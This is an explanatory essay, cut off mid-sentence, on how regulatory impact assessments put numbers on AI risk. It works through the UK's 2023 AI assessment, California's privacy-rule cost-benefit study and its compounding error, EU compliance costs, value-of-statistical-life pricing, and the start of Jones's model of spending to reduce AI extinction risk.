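# Putting numbers on AI risk in regulatory impact assessment, and where the numbers stop informing

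## What does a regulatory impact assessment do with a risk?

A regulatory impact assessment is the official study a government carries out before it adopts a rule. Officials compare the rule's expected effects with those of the alternatives, which always include doing nothing. They usually use cost-benefit analysis, in which they express the good and bad effects in money, total each side, and compare the totals. US administrations of both parties have applied this method to regulation for nearly half a century. Gould (2024), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Polarized Times*, treats this as a puzzle because the parties split sharply on almost every other major issue of regulatory policy.

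The main benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents. Officials cannot observe this directly, so they have to estimate it. They do this routinely for car brakes and food hygiene, but they have far less practice with artificial intelligence. They have the least practice with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), where the gravest harms people fear have no track record.

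A regulatory impact assessment counts the harm from AI that a rule prevents as a benefit of the rule. It counts any good that AI would have done, had the rule not slowed it, as a cost.

### From a problem to a net present value

Officials begin by stating what is going wrong and why firms and their customers will not fix it unaided. Reviewers take this step seriously. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which reviews these assessments in the UK, passed one on new rules for local planning committees but still wanted a clearer distinction between the problems that call for intervention and the government's wider objectives.

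Officials then set a baseline, which is their forecast of what will happen if the government does not adopt the rule. They measure every cost and benefit against it. If firms are already making their products safer, the baseline includes the improvement expected without the rule, so officials do not count it as a benefit.

Then officials list the options (a ban, a standard, a labelling duty, no action) and estimate what each would change. They quantify the effects they can, as in "50 fewer deaths a year", and then monetise those they can put a price on, so an effect may be quantified but not monetised.

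Costs and benefits arrive in different years, so officials discount them, counting a later dollar for less than one today. A sum F that arrives in t years has a present value of F / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Discounting changes little over a few years, but over a century it can remove almost all of a sum's value. $1 billion of damage a hundred years away has a present value of about $52 million at a rate of 3%, and about $1.2 million at 7%.

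Officials subtract discounted costs from discounted benefits to get the net present value, and report it alongside a written description of whatever they could not monetise. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the American manual for these studies, Circular A-4, covers the same topics, with parts on the baseline, the need for action, the alternatives, benefits and costs, uncertainty and discount rates.

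### Expected loss, in a case where it works

A risk enters this procedure as an expected loss: the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm.

Expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Take an invented case. Two million electric heaters of one model have a faulty thermostat. Fire-service records show that in any year one heater in 20,000 starts a small fire, which costs $20,000 on average, and one in 200,000 starts a serious fire, which costs $400,000. The expected loss per heater is $20,000/20,000 plus $400,000/200,000, or $1 plus $2, which makes $3 a year. For all two million heaters it is $6 million a year. (If the fires also killed people, officials would add the deaths at the value of a statistical life, a price derived from what people pay for small cuts in risk.)

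A proposed rule would make the manufacturer fit a cut-out switch, at a one-off cost of $15 million. Laboratory tests show that the switch prevents 80% of fires of both kinds. The heaters have five years of use left. The rule therefore saves $4.8 million a year over that time, which is worth about $22 million today at a discount rate of 3%. Subtracting the cost leaves a net present value of about $7 million. At 7% it is still nearly $5 million, so there is no need to argue about the discount rate here.

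A different baseline can turn the rule's net benefit into a net loss. Suppose a sprinkler law already on the books will halve the damage from heater fires. Expected loss without the rule is then $3 million a year, of which the switch saves $2.4 million. Those savings come to about $11 million over five years, so the rule makes a net loss of $4 million, even though the heater, the switch and its price haven't changed.

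The method works well on heaters because there are many of them. With about 100 small fires and 10 serious ones a year, the actual damage in most years will be reasonably close to the estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, analysts will see the error in the next year's records.

Officials calculated the rule's benefit by multiplying three inputs: the probability of the harm, the monetary value of the harm, and the share of the harm that the rule removes. If any one of these is ten times too high, the benefit will be too. In the heater case, officials had reliable sources for all three: fire-service records, repair and medical bills, and laboratory tests. For frontier AI, all three are in dispute. To estimate the third, an official would need to know how often a safety test or a reporting duty prevents a catastrophe, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

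The heaters are a case of risk in the economist's narrow sense, because the possible outcomes and their approximate frequencies are known. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, the evidence does not settle the probabilities, or even the list of possible outcomes. Much of the risk from frontier AI is of this kind. A proposal for regulating frontier AI from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, concedes considerable uncertainty and disagreement over how to identify and measure the risks, and over when they will arise. The line between risk and deep uncertainty is not sharp, and some AI harms, such as fraud, leave records that an analyst can count. But an official can enter a probability that has no evidence behind it, and the formula will still produce a result, as it did for the heaters, with no sign that the probability is unfounded.

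### Who requires the study, and who checks it

In the United States, the duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order requires federal agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office in the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The most important rules need a full analysis of costs and benefits. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from July of that year, puts the main threshold at an effect on the economy of $100 million or more in a year. A 2023 order had raised it to $200 million. OIRA normally reviews a rule twice, before the agency publishes the proposal for public comment and again before it issues the final rule.

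Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to agencies "on the development of regulatory analysis". It was first issued in 2003 and has lasted through six presidential administrations, according to Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft of its one big revision, issued in November 2023. The journal version of *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, from the George Washington University centre, gives the new default discount rate as 2.0% and notes that the text kept a global point of view in deciding whose gains and losses to count. In January 2025 President Trump, in Executive Order 14192, directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 one. Officials in late 2026 are therefore most likely to be using the older text, which has default rates of 3% and 7% and focuses on people in the United States.

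This matters little for heaters but a great deal for a worldwide catastrophe, because Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

British departments follow the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, and the Regulatory Policy Committee checks their assessments. The committee's eight independent experts give opinions on whether an assessment is fit for purpose, according to its *Membership* page. The committee dates from 2009, rates each assessment red or green, and is only advisory, according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing 'fundamental' red tape watchdog*. It received 77 submissions in the year to 2025, and a new framework moved its scrutiny to an earlier stage, when members look mainly at the reasons for acting and the choice of options, according to *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025).

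In March 2026 a Treasury official told members of parliament that the government was considering abolishing the committee but had not decided, according to *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Royal Statistical Society and the charity Sense about Science wrote to the prime minister in April. In their letter (RSS, 2026), the signatories credited the committee with spotting significant errors in departments' calculations and said they wanted any plan to abolish it put to Parliament and the public.

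On 24 November 2026, the committee's chair, Gibson (2026), complained about a different gap in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*. Departments must review many rules within five years to check whether they worked, and forty of these reviews were overdue. This failing is more serious for the quality of risk estimates than it looks, because such a review is one of the few occasions when officials have to compare the forecast with what happened.

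Political pressure in Britain is mostly about the costs of regulation. At the October Budget the government restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit meant to cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25% (Business Quarter, *Government revives business regulation reform executive*, 2026). *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that the government should control policy costs too, because departments are under constant pressure to regulate while the costs fall outside their own budgets. This is a fair point about incentives, but it does not improve the estimate of the harm that a rule prevents.

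The European Commission assesses its own major proposals under its Better Regulation guidelines. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel inside the Commission, reads the draft assessments, and a proposal normally needs the board's favourable opinion to go forward.

### How far a weak study can stop a rule

Evidence up to mid-2024 suggests that OIRA and the courts seldom block an American rule because of a poor analysis, although both can.

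Many of the analyses are thin. Cecot and Hahn (2020) examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22%) had numbers for at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled the rule. OIRA's staff of roughly 50 can push for improvements, but they cannot long delay a rule the president wants. Dudley (2022) found that about 6% of rules were withdrawn during review, for all kinds of reasons, and under 1% were formally returned to the agency. Some administrations have been stricter. In 2001, George W. Bush's OIRA returned 14 rules with public letters explaining the defects.

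A thin study can even protect a rule. If an agency offers four pages of pros and cons, OIRA has little basis for arguing that the standard should be looser. A detailed study, like those agencies write for refrigerator energy efficiency, lets a reviewer point to the number at which costs overtake benefits, so doing the analysis properly may expose a rule to more pressure.

Opponents also challenge most large rules in court. Agencies typically lose about 30% of these cases, though by one count that Revesz and Livermore (2020) cite, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its cases by July 2019. Most challenges concern procedure or legal authority. When judges do review the economic analysis, they ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary or capricious", and they usually accept a disputed choice if the agency gives a sensible reason for it. In *Investment Company Institute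 v. CFTC* (2013), fund companies complained that the financial regulator had not quantified the value of data collection in preventing future crises. The appeals court upheld the rule because the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable".

An agency writing a rule against AI catastrophe would rely heavily on that precedent, but it is uncertain how much support the precedent will still provide. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The test for arbitrary decisions is separate and survives, but before the ruling lawyers disagreed on whether judges would also become less deferential when applying that test. These figures also omit rules that an agency dropped internally because its calculations looked unfavorable.

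### Which AI measures get a study at all

Whether a measure gets an impact assessment depends far more on its legal form than on the size of the stakes. Executive Order 12866 binds federal agencies but not Congress or the state legislatures, so a state can pass a law on frontier AI without anyone having compared its costs with its benefits. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what federal bills would cost, but it does not put a value on the harm they would prevent.

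Britain is different because it also assesses government bills. For example, the Regulatory Policy Committee has given an opinion on the parts of the Crime and Policing Bill that affect business. In the EU, the Commission assesses its own proposal, but the Parliament and member states may then rewrite the text heavily, seldom with a new assessment.

The US Commerce Department issues export controls on AI chips as rules, and OIRA can review them, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual public comment requirements and from most court review. The department therefore has much less reason to publish an analysis that would withstand challenge. A voluntary accord between a government and AI companies is not a rule, so the government has no duty to assess it.

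Agencies produce most of the remaining estimates. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, examines two measures that did receive official cost estimates. One is new regulations under California's consumer privacy law. The other is a proposal from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to require AI developers to report to the government.

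## What have official assessments of AI rules counted, and what have they left out?

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimated a net loss for each of three ways of regulating AI. The British government published it in March 2023 alongside a white paper, while officials were still asking firms for better evidence. The totals include no monetary value for the risks officials wanted to reduce, which the opening pages list as damage to physical and mental health, bias and discrimination, and infringements of privacy and individual rights.

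In the baseline, Britain changes nothing and the EU passes its AI Act as drafted in April 2021. Under option 1, existing regulators apply voluntary principles. Option 2, which the government preferred, gives those regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles and adds a small central team, with no new obligations on businesses. Option 3 creates a central AI regulator and imposes requirements modelled on the EU's.

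| Over ten years, 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5% | Option 1: voluntary principles | Option 2: duty on regulators | Option 3: central regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Monetised benefits | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net present value | -£167.6m | -£351.1m | -£7,510.1m |
| "Reduced AI risks and harms" | Low | Medium | High |

On monetary grounds alone, the government should have done nothing. But officials also scored the options against their policy objectives, and they chose option 2 even though it loses £183.5 million more than option 1. They must have thought the improvements they hadn't priced were worth at least that much, but they never stated a value for them.

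### The one benefit with a price

The only benefit that officials monetised is extra profit for AI companies. They reasoned that regulation makes people trust AI more, and that people who trust it buy more of it. Here is their sum for options 1 and 2 in 2023:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232m × 10% = £2.7m

The 0.05 is the rise in public trust on a five-point survey scale, where officials assumed trust already stood at 4. It comes from expert opinions given for a supporting study by the consultancy Frontier Economics. In their log of assumptions, officials graded their confidence in this figure red, on a scale of green, amber and red.

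The 40% adjusts for regulation addressing only some of the things that put buyers off. Officials found five sources of perceived risk in the literature and judged that two of them (40%), social risk and security risk, related to AI regulation. This assumes that all five matter equally to buyers, which may not be true.

Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.02 points in perceived risk. Officials then multiplied that fall by a coefficient of 0.12 to convert it into a greater intention to buy. They took the coefficient from a statistical study of online shopping, graded it red, and called it a weak assumption because the study was not about AI or software. They then treated the result, 0.0024, as a 0.24% rise in the industry's revenue. This is the oddest step, since the coefficient describes questionnaire answers, and a small shift in what people say they intend to buy need not produce an equal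 percentage shift in what they spend.

The last two numbers are firmer. The £11,232 million is the estimated revenue of the UK's AI industry in 2023, which officials calculated as about 47% of all spending on AI technology. The 10% is a typical profit margin for British companies, taken from national statistics.

A second chain of effects, from trust to data sharing to productivity, adds £0.1 million a year. Officials found no reasonable evidence for one of its inputs, a score of 3 for current data availability.

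The two chains together come to £35.9 million over ten years. When officials varied the trust and purchasing assumptions, the total ranged from £4.2 million to £121.6 million. They acknowledged that the estimates carried a large degree of uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the sum depends on how reassured the public feels, not on how much harm the rules prevent. Rules that reassured people equally but prevented no harm would produce the same figure.

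### Where the costs came from

Officials worked out the costs in far more detail. They assumed that one employee at each small AI firm would read 60 pages of new guidance at three minutes a page, at a labour cost of £36.45 an hour, or £109 per firm. A large firm would have twenty people read it. Option 3 has a longer text, so reading it would cost a small firm £197. Across all affected firms, reading would cost £33.7 million under option 3, more than half of the total benefits officials counted for that option.

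The cost of complying is much larger. For option 3, officials started from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, helped prepare for the European Commission. After converting to pounds and British wages, they put the cost at £36,981 for each high-risk AI system and £3,305 for other systems that interact with people. For options 1 and 2 they took 10% of these figures, assuming that firms would do some work to follow the principles even if they didn't have to. The 10% is marked in the log with the note "No evidence to support this estimate".

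The department also said it had no evidence for the share of firms that would take any action. This matters most for option 3. In the worked example for 2023, the total compliance cost is £561.6 million, of which £512.8 million falls on businesses that use AI but are not AI companies. Officials assumed that 40% of these businesses would have to act, and that each would pay half of what an AI company pays. They graded both assumptions red and said they had no evidence for either. About nine-tenths of the compliance cost in that example depends on these two percentages.

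Officials tested how much the estimated loss under option 3 changed with different assumptions. The loss shrinks to £4.4 billion if fewer businesses have to act. It grows to £21.9 billion if a third of systems count as high-risk, the share firms reported in one survey, rather than the 8.1% in the main estimate. Officials took this spread as a further reason to avoid option 3.

The tests could not have made option 3's monetised benefits exceed its costs, however. Even in the most generous case, those benefits are £187.8 million, against costs in the billions. No test varied the amount of harm prevented, because there was no figure for it. Officials therefore treated uncertainty about costs as a reason for caution in regulating, but had no way to treat uncertainty about harm as a reason to regulate.

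### Two larger numbers outside the total

The assessment tries to put a monetary value on one harm, workplace discrimination, which a consultancy had estimated to cost the UK £127 billion. Officials assumed that AI was responsible for 1% of that discrimination and that regulation would cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by 10%. The benefit would then be £127 million, which they rounded to "roughly £100m".

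They presented this as a case study and kept it out of the total. That was reasonable, because the 1% and the 10% are illustrations, not findings. According to a footnote, officials could not get hold of the original report, so they did not know what period the £127 billion covered. That missing detail could change the sign of the official result. If the £100 million is a one-off gain, adding it still leaves option 2 with a loss of about £250 million. If it recurs every year, it is worth about £830 million over the ten years, and option 2 shows a gain of about £480 million.

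Officials also estimated that clearer regulation might raise business spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025. They rightly left this out of the total too, since spending is not the same as benefit. A firm that spends £1 million on software gains only what the software is worth to it above £1 million. Still, both exclusions lower the estimated benefit. Leaving out an effect because it is too uncertain changes the total exactly as setting it to zero would, and zero is a poor estimate of how much harm a safety rule prevents.

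### California puts a price on prevented harm

The California Privacy Protection Agency went much further and put a dollar value on a harm its rules would prevent. State law requires a standardised assessment for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million, which this package easily exceeded. The rules require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity every year, to assess risks before processing personal data in certain ways, and to tell people when software makes significant decisions about them and let them opt out. The agency deleted the words "artificial intelligence" from earlier drafts, but the rules still have a large effect on AI, according to Goodwin's *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations on Risk Assessments, Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a law firm's briefing.

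*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the package would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in its first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. Audits account for about $2.0 billion of the first-year cost. The rules on automated decisions account for $835 million, which the economists calculated in a way typical of such estimates. They assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law used such software, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%, and averaged the results.

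They entered no benefit against that $835 million. They expected the rules on automated decisions to reduce discrimination and give people more control over their data, but found no data to quantify either benefit. All of the quantified benefit comes from less cybercrime as a result of the audits and risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* confirms that this was the only benefit the agency quantified.

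The calculation has three steps. The economists took the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 from seven kinds of cybercrime, such as ransomware and fraud through hijacked business email, and projected them forward. That gave reported losses of $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036. They then divided by 0.20, on the assumption that victims report only a fifth of these crimes. Finally they assumed that the new rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses. For 2036:

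$105.2bn ÷ 0.20 × 12.6% = $66.3bn

The same steps give $1.5 billion for 2027. By the end of the decade the rules appear to pay for themselves many times over.

### The growth rate

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed the rules. Its campaign paper, *California Privacy Protection Agency*, argued that the agency had exceeded the authority voters gave it. The Chamber also paid two consultants, Genest and Williams, to review the economics. It had an obvious interest in what their report, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (2024), would find, but the report's central point is arithmetic that anyone can check.

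Behnke and colleagues calculated an annual growth rate by dividing the total percentage increase from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, which they counted as eight. They then compounded that rate, applying each year's growth to the previous year's larger total. Compounding a simple average overstates growth. If a quantity doubles in ten years, its simple average growth is 10% a year, but compounding at 10% a year for ten years would multiply it by 2.6. The compound rate that doubles it in ten years is 7.2%, the geometric average.

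Business email fraud shows the size of the mistake. Reported losses from it rose about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023, a geometric average of 24.29% a year. The assessment's method gives a growth rate of 44.77% a year, which would have made losses rise 13-fold over the same period. For corporate data breaches, the assessment's method gives 66.11% and the geometric average is 30.04%. Over the thirteen years from 2023 to 2036, losses would grow more than 700-fold at the higher rate and about 30-fold at the lower one.

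Using geometric averages, Genest and Williams calculated reported losses of $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion, a cut of more than 90%. They put the corrected saving from the rules at $6.7 billion, but $9.2 billion divided by 0.20 and multiplied by 12.6% is $5.8 billion. This error is small compared with the one they found.

The size of the projected losses was also a warning sign. If reported losses of $105.2 billion are a fifth of the true total, these seven kinds of cybercrime would cost California more than $520 billion a year by 2036. The consultants compared this with the entire current output of the state's business and professional services. Firms would spend heavily on security long before losses got that high, whatever the law required, but the assessment's baseline assumed they would do nothing as their losses multiplied.

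### The 12.6% and the 20%

With the growth rate corrected, the saving in 2036 is $5.8 billion. This is still well above the ongoing cost, which the assessment puts at about $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion a year, so the correction alone does not undermine the case for the rules. That case then depends on the other two numbers, which are harder to defend than to correct.

The 12.6% comes from IBM's 2023 report on data breaches. Costs for organisations with a high level of non-compliance with existing security regulations averaged $5.05 million per breach, about $560,000 or 12.6% more than the overall average. Behnke and colleagues called this a reasonable, even conservative, proxy for the losses the new rules would prevent.

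The IBM figure compares the cost of a breach between two groups of firms. It does not show that compliance caused the difference, since firms that neglect the rules probably neglect much else. It also does not show that an audit prevents breaches, or that a new regulation makes careless firms careful. On the last point, Genest and Williams note that enacting more regulations does not create more compliance with the existing ones.

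They also went through the 59 works in the assessment's bibliography and found only two that dealt with whether measures like these reduce successful attacks. According to the consultants, neither supports the claim that they do. Behnke and colleagues had cited one of the two, a study by Slapnicar and colleagues, because it linked effective audits to more mature risk management. Genest and Williams replied that the same study found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks. Better procedures may well reduce losses eventually, but the assessment needed an estimate of losses, which the study's figure for procedures did not provide.

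The 20% reporting rate has an even narrower basis. The FBI had found that about a fifth of the victims of Hive, a ransomware operation, reported the attack. The economists had no reporting rates for the other crimes, so they applied this one to all seven crimes, which multiplied the benefit by five. Ransomware made up only about 1% of the losses in 2023. The FBI's figure is also a share of victims, not of dollars lost. If people are more likely to report large losses than small ones, the unreported losses are much smaller than the assessment's estimate.

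Removing the fivefold multiplier reduces the corrected saving in 2036 to about $1.2 billion. Without evidence for the 12.6%, we can't tell whether the saving would be that large or zero.

### What the critics counted

Genest and Williams argued that the assessment understated costs as well, and some of their points are sound. The wage rates left out employers' payments for things like health insurance and pensions, and adding 30% for these would raise the first-year cost by more than $1 billion. The assessment also counted only businesses with employees in California, although many firms elsewhere sell to Californians and would have to comply.

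Their best point is that Behnke and colleagues treated costs and benefits inconsistently. When Behnke and colleagues estimated what the risk assessments would cost, they attributed most of the cost of abandoned projects to existing law and so counted it in the baseline. When they estimated the benefits, they credited the new rules with large changes in how businesses behave. If the rules change behaviour enough to prevent billions in crime, some of the cost of that change should be attributed to the rules too.

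The consultants then estimated losses in a similar way. They cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, applied the 7% to California to get $400 billion a year by 2036, and wrote that rules holding back even a small fraction of this would cost tens of billions a year. They offered no evidence that a right to opt out of automated decisions would hold back any particular fraction. "A small fraction of $400 billion" has the same structure as "1% of £127 billion" in the British case study, but the British officials called theirs an illustration and left it out of their conclusion. Genest and Williams concluded that the rules would probably produce a net loss, but they had shown only that the official gain was unreliable.

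### Did anyone correct it?

The California Department of Finance reviews these studies for the state. In September 2024, about six weeks before the consultants reported, it wrote to the agency that it "generally concurs with the methodology", with some exceptions (California Department of Finance, 2024). The department did not mention the growth rate.

Even so, several of its exceptions look like symptoms of the error. Behnke and colleagues had fed the cybercrime savings into a model of the whole state economy. Finance asked why investment in every part of the economy would rise by $257 billion, or nearly 36%, by 2036. It also asked why the ratio of the state's output to its tax revenue would jump to 46 to 1 when the recent average was about 16 to 1. It noticed that the percentages given for tax revenue implied a state revenue of roughly $2 trillion, far above the real figure. But the reviewers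 did not trace the investment figure back to the spreadsheet line where the savings became far too large.

The California Privacy Protection Agency had several chances to fix the line after that. It issued its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) three weeks after the consultants' report. In its February 2025 comments on the rules, the Chamber repeated the charge of an arithmetical error (CalChamber, 2025). The agency's board approved the final text that July.

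The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, dated August and September 2025, gives the final official figures. Costs are $4.8 billion over ten years, roughly half the earlier estimate. Benefits rise from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, for a total of $282 billion. The statement refers readers to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* for details.

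Those figures are very hard to reconcile with a corrected growth rate. With geometric averages, none of the seven crimes grows faster than about 30% a year, so the total cannot either. Reported losses would then rise from $9.2 billion in 2036 to at most $12 billion in 2037. Under the assessment's own method, that would mean a benefit of about $7.5 billion, about one-fifteenth of the official figure.

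Alongside the adopted rules, the form lists a stricter alternative that would cover more firms, cost $19.6 billion and bring a benefit of $186 billion. Taken literally, these figures mean the stricter version would cost four times as much as the adopted rules and prevent a third less crime. The $186 billion is exactly ten times $18.6 billion, the average yearly benefit of the original proposal in the 2024 assessment. Officials seem to have reused the old total for the alternative and calculated a new one for the adopted rules over a period starting and ending a year later. Dropping 2027 from the old series and adding $111 billion for 2037 gives about $296 billion, close to the official $282 billion. Most likely, the agency never corrected the error, and moving the period by a year made it worse, because the last year of a fast-growing series is always the largest.

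The CPPA's rules on automated decision-making and risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, with some requirements phased in over several years, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*. By the official figures, they return about $59 for every dollar spent. That figure is not evidence that the rules are good, though they may well be.

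### Costs per system, benefits in words

The European Commission's April 2021 assessment of the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits, chiefly safety and the protection of fundamental rights, in words.

The British officials drew on the supporting study for that same assessment and estimated a cost of £36,981 per high-risk system, more than twice the top of the Commission's range. Such estimates depend heavily on how much of the work an analyst thinks firms would do anyway. Costs are easier to count than harms, but an official cost can look like a measurement and still vary severalfold with that assumption.

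The number of high-risk systems was uncertain, as was the cost of each. In a survey about the EU's law, a third of firms thought their systems might count as high-risk, a much larger share than the Commission had expected. Each additional high-risk system raises compliance costs and presumably the harm prevented, if the extra systems really are dangerous, but only the costs have a figure.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act through its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. It supported the package with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, and said the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Such savings are easy to calculate once compliance costs have been estimated, because a firm that spends €10,000 to meet a duty saves €10,000 when the duty is dropped. But in 2021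 the Commission had not put a monetary value on the harm that the duties would prevent, so it had no figure to subtract from the savings.

In the UK's March 2026 assessment of its options on copyright and AI, officials declined to monetise the effects. The options differ over whether AI developers may train their models on copyrighted work without permission. Without a net figure, the assessment can't mislead readers with one, but it also gives them no way to tell a large effect from a small one. A minister who wants a number will find one in a study funded by someone else.

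Industry-funded studies tend to price the costs of AI rules but not the benefits. One study of the EU's cloud and AI proposal, for example, left the security benefits unpriced. Industry funding does not make a cost estimate wrong, and firms often know their own costs better than officials do. But companies that will pay for compliance have good reason to commission studies of the costs, while the people a rule would protect from harm don't know who they are, so they don't commission studies of the benefits.

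### Invoices on one side

Complying with a rule means paying for specific work, such as 60 days of a developer's time or an auditor's report. An analyst can estimate these costs before the rule exists by multiplying wages by hours. There is no equivalent bill for a harm that the rule prevents, because the harm never takes place.

Official procedure adds to the imbalance. California agencies enter a rule's total cost on a form, but according to the form, the law encourages a dollar value for benefits without specifically requiring one. In the British summary sheets, "-£351.1m" is in a box on the first page, while the description of the harms as "Medium" appears far into the document.

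Leaving out the AI harm that rules would prevent does not always make the rules look bad. Neither Britain nor California knew how much of this harm its rules would prevent, yet Britain's preferred option shows a net loss and California's package shows a very large net gain. The results differ because cybercrime victims file complaints with the FBI, which gave the Californian economists a series of dollar figures to extend. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people whom software has wrongly turned down for a job or a loan. Preventing that harm was one of the main reasons for regulating AI, but neither assessment included a value for it in its total.

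## How is a risk of death priced, and does the price hold for extinction?

Agencies that regulate cars, medicines and air pollution routinely put a price on a death, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The British and Californian assessments did not, but some economists now apply the VSL to the risk that AI kills everyone.

### What people pay for a small cut in risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would have died. Together they pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. For a single person, it is the payment divided by the cut in risk:

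VSL = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives a similar example with 100,000 people paying $100 each. It warns that the resulting $10 million is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Rescuers will spend far more than that to reach a trapped miner whose name they know, and most people would not agree to die tomorrow for any sum. The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not a measure of what a person is worth.

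Economists get the figure from wages and from surveys. In a wage study, they compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, after adjusting for things like education and region. If roofers run an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and earn $1,000 more than similar workers, the VSL is again $10 million. In a survey, economists simply ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones tend to use surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

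Both methods have well-known faults. Workers may misjudge their risks, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do. In surveys, people often say they would pay almost as much for a small cut in risk as for one ten times larger, so the VSL can change nearly tenfold depending on the size of the cut in the question.

### The figures in use

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects inflation and income growth.

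The US health department (HHS) has almost the same central figure, $14.1 million for 2026, but also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, explains that the department takes 2013 values from a review of studies and adjusts them each year. The department assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, so the central figure reaches $15.6 million by 2035.

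OMB does not prescribe a value of a statistical life (VSL) in its 2003 Circular A-4. It tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission nevertheless decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, then withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

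An agency can also stop using the number. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports that the EPA, which had long valued a life at about $11.7 million, stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in January 2026 and counted only what pollution rules cost companies. Until then, agencies under both parties had broadly agreed on how to value deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*.

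British figures are much lower. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book valued a year of life in full health at £70,000. The 2026 revision kept the book's analytical foundations, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. British officials have valued preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Incomes differ by far less than that, so most of the gap must come from differences in method.

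### Jones's model of AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known attempt to price AI extinction this way. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so comparable spending might make sense. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little sign that 4% was the right amount to give up.

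Jones then uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. US output per head is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove that risk. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, Jones puts that sacrifice at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

That is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. To work out how much is worth spending, Jones builds a model in which one person stands for the whole population and chooses how much to spend on safety:

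maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here y is income, x is spending on safety, and c is what remains for consumption. The person gets satisfaction u(c) from consuming, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of surviving to enjoy V. The best x is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety reduces satisfaction now by as much as it raises the expected discounted value of the rest of life.

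Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along this curve:

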